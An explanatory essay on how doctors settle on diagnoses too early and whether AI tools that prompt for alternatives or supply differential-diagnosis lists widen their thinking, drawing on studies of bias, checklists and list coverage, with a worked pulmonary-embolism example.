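# Designing AI to widen human hypotheses rather than replace human judgment

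## How people settle on an answer too early, and what an AI could offer

Doctors usually have to decide which disease explains a patient's complaints before all the evidence is in. Artificial intelligence can help in two ways. In recommendation support, a program gives the answer it rates highest, and the doctor accepts or rejects it. In hypothesis support, a program offers possibilities, or evidence about them, and the doctor chooses. Medicine is a good place to find out whether such help widens a person's thinking or replaces it, because programmers have been writing diagnostic aids since the 1970s, and doctors have been trying them, or more often ignoring them, for about as long.

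### A chest pain with two explanations

A 52-year-old man sees his general practitioner (GP) about a pain in the right side of his chest that began three days ago and hurts when he breathes in. He has a dry cough, slight shortness of breath, and a temperature of 37.9°C. The GP hears a few crackles at the base of the right lung, diagnoses a lower respiratory tract infection, and sends him home with an antibiotic. He actually has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has traveled from a vein in his leg and lodged in an artery of the lung. He had flown home from Singapore the week before and his left calf had been sore ever since, but the GP didn't ask about travel or his legs, and the man saw no reason to mention them. The antibiotic won't treat the clot, and a second clot could kill him.

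The patient is fictional, but the pairing of diseases comes from a study by Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*. They gave English GPs nine simulated patients to diagnose. In each case, a more common disease than the true one could explain some of the symptoms.

It was reasonable for the GP to think of infection first, because chest infections are far more common than clots. Doctors tend to think of common illnesses first. The physicians in *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation* read case histories that fitted both a common, milder disease and a rarer, more serious one. The order in which they thought of diagnoses reflected how common each disease is, as well as the symptoms in the case. This habit usually works well. The GP's mistake came later, in the questions that followed.

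### How the first ideas steer the rest

The usual account of those next few minutes dates from the 1970s. At Michigan State University, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka asked experienced doctors and students to think aloud while examining standardized patients (people who present the same complaint every time). Their book, *Medical Problem Solving*, came out in 1978. A group at McMaster University in Canada filmed consultations and played the tape back to the doctor to aid recall. Norman (2005), who reviewed this work in *Research in clinical reasoning*, notes that both groups found that doctors think of several diagnoses within a few minutes, then gather data to rule them in or out. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) give a starker summary of the Michigan work, in which doctors think of one diagnosis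 or very few in the first few seconds.

Elstein and Schwarz (2002) explain in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* that a doctor considers what else should be present if a hypothesis were true, then looks for it. An infection predicts cough, fever and noises in the lung, so the GP asks about the cough, takes the temperature and listens to the chest, and finds all three. An infection doesn't predict a sore calf, so the GP doesn't ask about one. The hypothesis also affects how the GP interprets findings. The man's pulse is 104, which either a clot or a fever would explain, so the GP writes it down and moves on. Kostopoulou and colleagues warn of both habits, skipping a question and explaining away an odd finding, and give them as reasons why advice late in a consultation may do little good.

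Norman's review also reports that students and experts approached diagnosis in much the same way. The experts thought of better diagnoses, though not more of them or sooner, and the accuracy of those early ideas strongly predicted the final answer. Success on one problem was only weakly related to success on another, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3. So a program that suggests pulmonary embolism to a GP who hadn't thought of it is intervening at the step where experts have their advantage.

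*Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment* (Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues, 2008) uses HyGene (short for "hypothesis generation"), a computer simulation of memory, to explain why so few diagnoses come to mind. In the model, clinical findings activate similar cases in long-term memory. The most strongly activated diagnoses then enter working memory, which holds only the few things a person can keep in mind at once. The person judges how likely each diagnosis is by comparing it with the others in working memory.

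As a simplified example, suppose infection has a strength of 6 in the GP's memory, muscle strain 2 and embolism 2. With all three in mind, the GP judges the probability of infection to be 6 out of 10, or 60%. If embolism never comes to mind, that rises to 6 out of 8, or 75%, though nothing about the patient has changed. Thomas and colleagues say that errors in generating hypotheses cascade into errors of judgment, and evidence from real doctors points the same way. Kourtidis and colleagues cite work by Donald Redelmeier and others in which listing specific alternatives, instead of a catch-all "other", lowered the probability that people gave to the favored diagnosis.

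Elstein later came to doubt this account. By 2002 he and Schwarz were writing that experts often don't test hypotheses explicitly in familiar cases. They recognize the pattern, and keep the step-by-step method for cases they find hard. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* reprints a 1985 passage in which Christine McGuire complained that labels which "pop" into a doctor's head look more like template-matching than hypotheses. If anything, this makes matters worse for the man with chest pain, because his case looks easy. A GP who recognizes a chest infection on sight has no sense of having chosen between explanations, and so has no reason to consult a program about the choice.

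### Closing, anchoring and trusting the machine

Premature closure means settling on an answer and no longer considering reasonable alternatives before the evidence justifies it. Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer or figure one has met. Writers often run the two together: UCSF CODEX's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a 2025 primer on diagnostic error, has a single entry for both in its table of biases. But they call for different help, and Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising an opinion in the light of evidence, shows why. For two competing diagnoses it reads:

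new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is under one diagnosis than under another. Suppose the GP starts with odds of 1 to 9 for a clot against an infection, which is a 10% chance if those are the only candidates. She then learns of the flight and the sore calf, which together are, say, six times as likely with a clot. The odds become 6 to 9, or 40%. A GP who anchors learns the same facts but goes up to perhaps 20%. Elstein and Schwarz describe how people adjust from a starting point but typically not far enough. A GP who has closed never finds out about the calf, so she doesn't update the odds at all. She needs somebody to bring up the clot, whereas the GP who anchors already has it in mind and needs to see how much the calf should count.

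People don't always stick with their first idea, though. Elstein and Schwarz also report that later information in a case gets more weight than earlier information. Lange (2011), in the dissertation *Hypothesis Generation*, found this effect in some circumstances but not others, and also found that people discard hypotheses when they meet inconsistent evidence. Evidence can therefore displace a first idea if someone collects it.

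Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. UCSF CODEX has no entry for it but lists a related term, automation complacency, which means overconfidence in an automated machine or process. Automation bias could defeat the purpose of using an AI to keep people from settling on an answer too early, because a GP who replaces her own first idea with the program's first idea has settled just as early as before. The behavior to watch for is deference, which means adopting the machine's answer, or staying within its list, without weighing the evidence oneself.

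### How many errors begin this way

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) is the best-known attempt to count the causes of diagnostic error. It examined 100 errors involving internists, who are specialists in adult medicine. Some came to light when an autopsy contradicted the diagnosis, others through hospital quality checks or voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and noted every factor that seemed to have contributed. Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, they found 548 factors. Cognitive factors, meaning faults in the doctor's knowledge, information gathering or reasoning, played a part in 74% of all cases. System factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, played a part in 65%, so nearly half of the cases must have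 involved both. The most common single cause was premature closure, which means no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was uncommon, though other researchers dispute this finding.

These are verdicts by people who knew how each story ended. The calf is an obvious clue to anyone who has heard about the clot. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) measured this effect by giving 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of biases, and asking which biases each case showed. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was right, and 3.45 when it implied an error. They also disagreed about which biases were present, with agreement beyond chance ranging from 0.000 to 0.044, or virtually none. Knowing the outcome also affects how people grade a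 colleague. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee GPs read cases that were identical except for the last sentence, which reported the outcome. They scored the diagnostic decisions 6.26 out of 10 when the outcome was good and 5.25 when it was bad.

The 2005 figures are also limited because Graber and colleagues looked only at errors. Doctors who stop early at a diagnosis of chest infection are right in a great many cases, and those cases go unreported. Without them, we can't say how much stopping early raises the risk of a mistake. Premature closure ranked first, which is a decent reason to test remedies for it, but we can't tell from the ranking how many errors a remedy would prevent.

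### Programs that return a list

A differential diagnosis is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A differential-diagnosis generator is a program that takes a patient's details and lists these conditions. The older generators mentioned most often are QMR, Iliad, DXplain and Isabel.

QMR (Quick Medical Reference) grew out of INTERNIST-1, a program by Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers at the University of Pittsburgh. Its makers wrote a profile for each disease, giving every finding one number for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. Each finding also has a number for how much it needs explaining, regardless of the disease. The program gives a disease points for the findings it would explain, and subtracts points for expected findings the patient lacks and important findings the disease doesn't explain.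 It then ranks the diseases by score. A chest infection would lose points for leaving the calf finding unexplained, but only if someone had entered that finding.

Iliad, from the University of Utah, relies mainly on Bayes's theorem, using estimates of how common each disease is and how often each finding occurs in people with and without it. DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, scores diseases against a table of weighted findings, much as QMR does. Isabel accepts ordinary phrases and looks for diseases whose textbook descriptions match them.

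A diagnostic program can produce a list of possible diagnoses from very little information. For their simulated patients, Kostopoulou and colleagues gave DXplain only the background (age, sex, risk factors, medications, past illnesses) and the reason for the visit, such as chest pain. Two GPs on the team then checked that the output suited British general practice. The lists ran from 9 to 22 diagnoses, with an average of 17, and every list included the correct diagnosis. List coverage, the share of cases in which the machine's list contains the correct answer, was therefore 100%. But there were only nine cases, all built by hand, so we can't predict from this result how a program would do on thousands of new patients.

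A language model relies on what it has learned from a vast quantity of text, not on a table of diseases and weights. It takes the GP's notes as she wrote them and generates its reply a piece at a time. It can list diagnoses, argue for and against each, question the patient directly, or give a single verdict, depending largely on its instructions. In exchange for this flexibility, the designer gives up some control, because nobody can look up the number that put embolism third on the list, and the same facts in different words may produce a different list.

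An AI can also settle on an answer too early. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built *CLIMB*, a test in which a language model interviews a simulated patient who has between one and four conditions. None of the six models tested identified the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews. The researchers then tested GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, on patients with two equally severe conditions. It found the condition whose symptoms opened the interview about twice as often as the other. When they changed the opening to include symptoms common to both conditions, the model found the second condition in 51% of cases, up from 37%. Diagnosing simulated patients with several diseases is a different problem from diagnosing one man with one clot. Still, a designer who wants a model to help doctors consider more possibilities has to check whether the model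 considers enough of them itself.

### Naming an answer or widening the field

Suppose the GP had a program open during the man's visit. With recommendation support, it takes the notes so far (52, chest pain, cough, mild fever) and returns "lower respiratory tract infection, 80%". That answer is reasonable given the notes, but it makes things worse because the GP now has a second opinion that matches her own. Or it returns "pulmonary embolism", and she either orders a scan or dismisses it as alarmist. In both cases she has one diagnosis to accept or reject, and the patient's outcome depends on the program's top answer.

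With hypothesis support, the program might list infection, pulmonary embolism, muscle strain, inflammation around the heart and a dozen other possibilities in no particular order. It might add findings that would help tell them apart, such as a swollen or tender calf, a recent operation or a long journey. The list has to include embolism, but the program doesn't have to rank it. The GP then has to follow it up, here by asking two questions and looking at a leg. This takes time, and a long list of frightening possibilities can lead to needless scans. The two kinds of support are also harder to separate in a working program than in theory. If the program sorts its list by probability and prints 80% beside the first item, most busy people will read that as a recommendation.

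A program that suggests hypotheses may have no effect on a GP's judgment. She may never open it. In a trial of Isabel that Kostopoulou and colleagues describe, junior doctors in a children's clinic sought and examined its advice only about 2% of the time. She may also read the program's suggestions and carry on as before. Kourtidis and colleagues ran three online experiments in which family physicians judged short patient scenarios with and without a list of suggestions. They found no clear and consistent effect on how certain the physicians were, how much more information they asked for, how they interpreted it, or how often they changed their minds.

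It can also fail because the GP defers to it. She may accept whatever diagnosis the program ranks first, or assume the list is complete and stop considering diseases that aren't on it. The same experiments suggested a less obvious danger, though only as a tendency in the data. When the most likely diagnosis was on the list, physicians who had already named it tended to ask for less information, interpret what they got as more favorable to that diagnosis, and become more certain of it. The GP with the chest-pain patient might read through seventeen diagnoses, find "lower respiratory tract infection" among them, and take that as confirmation of her own diagnosis.

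Counting correct diagnoses can reveal the first kind of failure but may miss deference entirely. A GP who copies "pulmonary embolism" from a list that happens to be right scores the same as one who asked about the patient's calf, and their scores differ only when the list is wrong.

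## Asking people for alternatives or supplying them

A program can prompt a GP to consider other diagnoses without containing any medical knowledge. Before she prescribes an antibiotic for a man with chest pain, it could display the question "What else could this be?" Such a prompt takes almost no work to build, suits every complaint, can't steer her toward a wrong disease and leaves the judgment entirely to her. A program that supplies the alternatives takes far more work to build and may omit the one that matters. If prompts worked well, few designers would have reason to build anything else.

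### Arguing against one's own answer

The psychological case for prompting starts from overconfidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked why people are surer of their answers than they should be. They measured this by calibration. A person is well calibrated if 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Most people are overconfident by this measure. In earlier studies that they review, people were right about 75% of the time when they claimed 90% confidence, and wrong about 20% of the time when they claimed to be certain.

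In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For one set of questions, they chose an answer and stated how confident they were. For a second set, they first spent about three minutes per question listing every reason they could find for and against each answer and rating the strength of each reason. They were much less overconfident on the second set, and most of the overconfidence that remained was in answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

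A second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, helped identify which part of this exercise improved calibration. People chose an answer first and then wrote down a reason. One group wrote the best reason for its choice, which changed nothing, presumably because people were already thinking of that reason. Another group wrote the best reason against its choice, and its calibration improved. A third group wrote one of each and improved only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Koriat and colleagues hadn't expected this third result, but they noticed that the group's opposing reasons were often mere qualifications of the favorable ones. They also concluded that effort alone didn't improve calibration, since writing a favorable reason takes effort too.

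People find it hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 volunteers asked to do so, 11 mostly wrote reasons in favor of their answer. In the first experiment, where everyone had written reasons on both sides, confidence still correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and at 0.00 with the strength of the first reason for the rejected one.

Designers of diagnostic tools should note that both answers were printed on the page, so the volunteers did not have to think of ancient Rome themselves. The exercise improved how people weighed two possibilities already in view. It mostly changed their confidence, and the share of correct answers moved only slightly. That would help a GP who anchors. If a GP who has closed is asked why this might not be an infection, she might wonder about the sharp pain on breathing in and get from there to a clot, but she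 also might not think of it.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) named the technique of thinking of reasons why one's first answer could be wrong. In two experiments with 150 participants, Lord and colleagues studied how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test a first impression of someone's personality. They prompted people to consider the opposite either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told a comparison group to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did.

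A person with a biased view usually thinks she is already being fair, and an instruction to be fair gives her nothing specific to do. The second method, which uses materials that bring the opposite possibility to a reader's attention, is closer to supplying a list of alternatives than to asking people for them.

The technique can work on experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts a figure to start from and found that those who listed arguments against it gave estimates further from it. Their explanation is that an anchor makes facts that agree with it easier to recall, and arguing against the anchor makes conflicting facts easier to recall too. Here again, though, the experts were arguing about a figure they had been given.

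### When other answers are hard to think of

In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported that asking people for too many alternatives could worsen hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one could have predicted it. In the second of two experiments, students read an account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who learned which side won, and then had to say what they would have predicted without knowing, gave that side a 58% chance of winning. Students who didn't know the result gave the same side 48%. Those who learned the result and also listed two ways the war could have gone differently gave 54%, which was not significantly lower than 58%. Those asked for ten ways gave 68%.

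The students who had thought hardest about a different result were the most convinced that it couldn't have happened. Sanna and colleagues attributed this to how difficult the task felt. Someone who struggles to find a seventh way for the Gurkhas to win concludes that there can't be many ways. By the same logic, a program that told the GP to list six other causes of chest pain might make her more confident that the cause is an infection.

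There are good reasons not to design around this finding. Lawrence Sanna left the University of Michigan after another scientist judged his data statistically implausible, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*. Evidence is also weak for the wider idea that people judge by how easily examples come to mind rather than by how many they find. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalyzed the published experiments and found that the average effect drops to about zero after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer ran four new studies, including a 661-person replication of an original experiment on the effect. In three of the four, people did find the longer recall task harder, but this made no difference to their confidence or to how they rated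 themselves.

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, tested whether asking for more alternatives backfires in medicine. They gave 186 students in Ireland four written cases and asked some for two alternative diagnoses and others for six. If struggling to think of alternatives makes people more confident in their first answer, the students asked for six should have become more confident in their first diagnoses. Confidence barely changed in either group.

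Their results do show a plainer problem with asking for alternatives. The students who were supposed to give six gave three on average. They may have run out of time, or the cases may not have allowed six sensible answers. But a doctor who can produce only three will tend to produce the three that come to mind most easily, which are the ones she least needed a prompt to consider.

### Checklists and structured reflection

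Doctors and medical teachers have built checklists, mnemonics and classes around considering the opposite. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose a standardized case with or without a debiasing exercise. The physicians believed the exercise worked, but it did not make them more accurate. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about such a tool could therefore get favorable answers even if the tool did not improve their diagnoses.

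Structured reflection, which Sílvia Mamede and colleagues developed, requires much more of the doctor. Lambe and colleagues set out the usual steps. The doctor writes down the first diagnosis that comes to mind, then goes back to the case to find evidence for and against it. She names other possible diagnoses and does the same for each, then ranks them all and chooses one. This is close to the table that Koriat and colleagues had their volunteers fill in, except that the doctor must also come up with the alternatives.

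Reflection has a better record than most techniques of its kind. In an earlier review, Lambe and others found it the most consistently successful approach, with five studies in its favor. In Mamede's 2008 experiment, it helped only in complex cases. Mamede and Henk Schmidt concluded in a later review that instructions help most when they send the doctor back to the evidence in the case, and that general advice to be careful helps much less. This agrees with what Lord and colleagues found about telling people to be fair.

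In the 2018 trial, however, reflection did not help. Students who wrote down only their first impression got 47% of the cases right. Those who reflected with two alternatives got 42%, and those with six got 41%, differences that chance could easily produce. Surprisingly, the reflecting students had written down the correct diagnosis in about 70% of cases, but they frequently chose another. They kept their first diagnosis 83% of the time. When they changed it, they went from wrong to right in 30 cases and from right to wrong in 40.

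Lambe and colleagues offer some plausible excuses for the method. Students may already reason step by step, so reflection adds little, and the cases were hard without being complex. But applying any of these results to a consultation, even the favorable ones, raises a further problem, because a written case contains all the evidence. A student who rereads the story of the man with chest pain will come across the sore calf whether or not she has thought of a clot. The GP can't discover the sore calf by reflecting on the notes, because it isn't in them.

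*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) is the broadest attempt to combine the experiments. This meta-analysis pools the results of 29 experiments with 2,732 medical students and professionals. The results varied much more than chance would explain, but much of that variation disappeared when the researchers removed three studies that had trained people with the tool before measuring its effect. In the remaining studies, the tools improved accuracy by a Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

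Hedges' g expresses a difference between two groups in terms of how widely individuals differ. It is calculated roughly like this:

g = (average score with the tool − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual scores, makes it possible to combine experiments that scored accuracy on different scales. A small correction allows for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.20 means that the average person with a tool does as well as someone at the 58th percentile without one. The unaided students in Lambe's trial had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so on that test 0.20 would mean about five more correct diagnoses in every hundred.

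A gain of five in a hundred is worth having if it takes little effort, and the meta-analysis recommends routine use of such tools. But it doesn't show whether designers should prompt people for alternatives or supply them, because it pools different kinds of tools and identified no factor associated with larger gains. The participants are another limitation. *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) reviewed 17 studies of attempts to reduce doctors' biases. Eight reported better diagnoses, five reported no improvement, and the other four measured something else. Of the 1,530 participants, only 30 were attending physicians, the fully trained doctors who supervise others in North American hospitals. None of the studies looked at decisions about real patients.

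### A prompt and a list, side by side

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared asking people for alternatives with supplying them. Ninety fourth-year medical students at the Charité hospital in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath. For each case, the student watched a 30-second video of an actor struggling for air, then chose from 30 tests, ranging from the patient's history and pulse to a chest X-ray. Students had to interpret the results unaided before giving a diagnosis. The share who diagnosed a case correctly ranged from 91% for pneumonia to 28% for a dangerously fast heart rhythm.

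The control group only gave a diagnosis at the end. The researchers asked a second group to write down every diagnosis they considered as they went along, and to rank them before deciding. The remaining students got the same instructions and an alphabetical list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. The list contained the right diagnosis for only three of their six cases, and the researchers swapped the two sets of three cases between students so that neither set was easier overall. They also warned the students that the right answer might be missing from the list.

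| Help given | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Right final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no list written | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt and a list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Prompt and a list without it | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

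Of the three kinds of help, only a list containing the right answer made a statistically significant difference to the final diagnosis. Students given such a list scored 0.75, against 0.49 for the control group. After adjusting for the difficulty of the cases, Kämmer and colleagues estimated the gain at 23 percentage points (confidence interval 11 to 34). Students given only the prompt scored 0.53, an estimated gain of 4 points (−5 to 14), and those given a list without the right answer scored 0.43, an estimated loss of 3 points (−15 to 9 for the change). Both of these intervals include zero.

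These tests compare each group with the control group. Kämmer and colleagues compared the prompt directly with the lists only for the diagnoses that students wrote down along the way, not for the final diagnosis. Students whose list included the right answer considered it in 89% of cases, significantly more than the 69% among students who had only the prompt. Since everyone with a list also had the prompt, the experiment measures what a list adds to a prompt, not what a list would do by itself.

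To get a case right, a student has to think of the diagnosis and then choose it. Assuming that everyone who finished with the right answer had also written it down earlier, the prompted students chose the right diagnosis in about 77% of the cases where they had thought of it (53 out of 69). With a helpful list, the figure was 84% (75 out of 89). If the students with the list had chosen no better than the prompted group, but had still thought of the answer more often, they would have scored about 68%. So roughly 15 of the 22 points between the two groups come from having the right diagnosis in mind more often.

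The same division suggests what may have gone wrong with the other list. Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis thought of it themselves in 66% of cases, almost as often as the prompted students (69%), but they chose it only about 65% of the time when they had thought of it. Some may have deferred to the list, dropping the right diagnosis for a listed one despite a clear warning, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Students with either list were also significantly more confident than the control group, so their confidence would not have shown which lists lacked the right diagnosis.

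The lists did not affect the search for evidence. Students in every group ordered between 22 and 24 of the 30 tests on average, and the tests they chose were about equally relevant. Nobody needed a new hypothesis to find new facts in this simulation, because most of the facts were available from a menu and the students selected most of them. The GP has no menu that includes "left calf", so a list might do more for her than it did for the students in Berlin, if she acts on it by asking questions.

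Kämmer and colleagues wonder whether their prompt was too weak. They asked students for "all" diagnoses without naming a number, and the students listed about four, roughly as many as doctors in other studies consider without any prompt. They suggest asking earlier, asking for a set number, or telling people how to search. Lambe did ask students for a set number, but those asked for six diagnoses listed the correct one no more often than those asked for two. Better search instructions might still help. At present, however, there is better evidence for showing doctors the name of a disease they have overlooked than for asking them to think of it. This approach depends on what the list covers, because the gain appeared only when the list included the correct diagnosis.

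### Bias or missing knowledge

To explain why a list should help when a prompt doesn't, we need to know why doctors miss diagnoses, which researchers have debated for years. Pat Croskerry is the best-known advocate of the view that the cause is how doctors think. *Cognitive debiasing; part 1 and part 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) starts from the rules of thumb that let experienced doctors recognize an illness quickly. These usually work well but can produce predictable errors, such as premature closure and anchoring. The remedies that follow from this view, as Tung and Melchiorre summarize them, include teaching doctors about biases, teaching habits such as considering the opposite, and building checklists and pauses into the work.

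Geoffrey Norman and colleagues put more of the blame on gaps in doctors' knowledge. In a 2017 paper they argued that these gaps cause many errors, that slow, deliberate reasoning goes wrong as well as fast reasoning, and that teaching doctors to spot their own biases achieves little. One of the best arguments for this view is that success on one problem only weakly predicts success on the next, as Norman noted in his earlier review. If some doctors were simply prone to settling on a diagnosis too early, they should do badly on all kinds of problems, whereas knowledge of lungs doesn't help with a rash. The argument isn't conclusive, because bias may also depend on the case. A sore calf that nobody mentions, for example, would mislead many doctors who are careful elsewhere. But bias is also hard to measure, since the physicians whom Zwaan and colleagues tested could hardly agree on which biases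 a case contained.

The two accounts give designers different expectations. If doctors have the knowledge but stop too soon, asking them for alternatives should help them recall the diagnosis. Supplying a list should also help, even if it omits the right answer, because reading 17 causes of breathlessness should make them consider more possibilities. If doctors lack the knowledge, or have never connected the disease with these symptoms, asking for alternatives won't help them recall the diagnosis. A list then helps if it includes the diagnosis, but is useless or misleading if it doesn't.

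The Berlin scores of 0.53, 0.75 and 0.43 look much more like the second pattern. Kämmer and colleagues also interpret them this way, and add their results to earlier evidence that giving doctors specific content helps more than general debiasing. The trial by O'Sullivan and Schofield also suggests this, as does a later study by Mamede and colleagues, which Tung and Melchiorre describe. That study tried to reduce availability bias, the habit of judging a disease likely because it comes easily to mind, by teaching physicians which features distinguish similar diseases. Tung and Melchiorre take this as a hint that knowledge of the diseases matters more than knowledge of reasoning errors.

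These results still don't settle the matter, partly because they are imprecise. The interval for the prompt in Berlin extends to a gain of 14 points. A real gain of five points, about what would be expected from the meta-analysis, is well within that interval. With only 90 students, the study was too small to detect a gain of that size.

The list's help is also hard to classify. It gave the students only the names of diseases. To pick the right one, a student generally had to know what that disease looks like on an X-ray or a heart trace, so most of those who gained from the list must have already known something about the answer but not thought of it at the right moment. The memory model of Thomas and colleagues describes this kind of failure. It could be classed as a knowledge problem, because better-organized knowledge would have come to mind, or as a bias, because something more familiar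 kept the answer from coming to mind.

Neither account explains the results of Lambe's students very well. They listed the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases but settled on it in only about 42%, so in more than a quarter of all cases they had listed the right answer and did not choose it. They may not have known enough to see which findings favored it, or they may have been too attached to their first idea. Giving them more possible diagnoses would not have fixed either problem.

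Students are still learning what the diseases are, so experiments with them are biased toward finding that errors come from missing knowledge. The GP in the example knows what a pulmonary embolism is and could probably list the risk factors if asked. Croskerry's view is most likely to hold for doctors like her, and a well-aimed question might be enough for them, but the trials in this area have included few such doctors. Mamede, who knows the evidence on reflection better than most, co-wrote both the 2013 papers with Croskerry and the 2017 paper with Norman, and it is consistent to think that both views are partly right.

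A better test would measure what each doctor knows about the disease separately from whether she thinks of it. Researchers could have GPs diagnose a set of cases with a prompt, a list or neither, and some weeks later ask them how each disease they missed presents. If prompts help the doctors who can answer and lists help the rest, each side would be right about some of the errors. Kämmer and colleagues had some of the data for such a test, since every student answered 22 questions on relevant knowledge before starting, but they used the scores only to confirm that the groups were alike.

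## Making a list that contains the right answer

The students Kämmer and colleagues tested in Berlin benefited from a list only when it included the correct diagnosis, and the researchers decided when it would. A designer can't decide this, because the program has to list pulmonary embolism based on whatever the GP has typed in. The designer therefore needs to know how often it will.

### How to measure coverage

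To measure list coverage, the designer collects cases in which later tests settled the diagnosis, enters what the doctor knew at the time, and counts how often the right disease appears on the list. This is easy in principle, but each step can inflate the result. A list of 50 diseases will include the right one more often than a list of five. A generous judge may accept "clotting disorder" as a match for pulmonary embolism. And people who write up a case afterwards tend to include the findings that revealed the diagnosis, so the patient's sore calf will be in the summary even if the doctor never asked about it.

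A coverage figure means little without the length of the list. Researchers often fix the length and report top-1, top-3 or top-10 accuracy, which is the share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the first one, three or ten items. Comparing these figures shows how much the extra items help. If top-3 accuracy is 50% and top-10 accuracy is 57%, a doctor using the longer list reads seven more diagnoses per patient, and the list includes the correct one for seven more patients in a hundred.

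### What the older programs achieved

*The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) is the fullest summary of the diagnostic programs that came before language models. It reviews 36 articles on 11 programs. On average, the programs' lists included the correct diagnosis 70% of the time (95% confidence interval 63 to 77). Among the well-studied programs, Isabel scored highest at 89%, while DXplain, QMR and Iliad scored between 62% and 68%.

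Some of this success comes from the length of the lists. QMR returned an average of 48.5 diagnoses per case in one study, and Isabel returned 13 in one study and 30 in another. In the few studies that counted only the first ten items, coverage ranged from 44% to 78%. The reviewers also judged most of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and software makers funded some of them.

Coverage doesn't reflect the other diagnoses on the list, which matter if the aim is to widen a doctor's thinking. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* compared lists from DXplain, Iliad, QMR and Meditel with those of ten expert clinicians, who also wrote up the 105 difficult cases used in the study. No program came first on every measure. Riches and colleagues report from the same study that the programs' lists contained only 27% to 39% of the experts' diagnoses, and that the experts judged only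 21% to 46% of the programs' suggestions appropriate.

The lists improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly, even though they usually contained the right answer. Five of the studies in the review compared people's answers before and after they consulted a program. The pooled gain was 0.15 standard deviations (0.09 to 0.21), enough to move an average doctor from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

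In the largest of the five studies, *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) recruited 216 people at three American medical centers, with equal numbers of faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year students. Each person listed possible diagnoses for nine hard cases drawn from real patients, first alone and then with one of two programs, QMR or Iliad. The correct diagnosis was on the person's own list in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it. People added the correct diagnosis in 12.0% of consultations but dropped it in 6.0%, so the lost diagnoses seem to have cancelled about half of the programs' benefit.

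Students gained more than residents and faculty, and QMR helped more than Iliad, even though QMR's database had 623 diseases and Iliad's had 920. There was no control group, so some people may have changed their lists because they looked at the case a second time, but that seems unlikely to explain why so many crossed out a correct diagnosis. Riches and colleagues also describe two studies in which clinicians ignored the correct diagnosis when the program suggested it, so high coverage doesn't prevent either mistake.

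### How much coverage is enough

The Berlin results make it possible to estimate how good a list must be before it does more good than harm. Students got 75% of cases right when their list included the answer, 43% when it didn't, and 49% with no help at all. For a program whose lists include the answer in a share *c* of cases:

expected accuracy = 0.75 × *c* + 0.43 × (1 − *c*) = 0.43 + 0.32 × *c*

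Expected accuracy equals the unaided 0.49 when *c* is 0.06 ÷ 0.32, or about 19%. On these figures, a program could omit the right diagnosis from four lists out of five and students would still do as well as they did unaided. At the 70% coverage that Riches and colleagues found, expected accuracy is about 0.65, a gain of 16 points. But students given only a prompt, which takes almost no effort to provide, scored 0.53, and a list needs about 31% coverage to match that.

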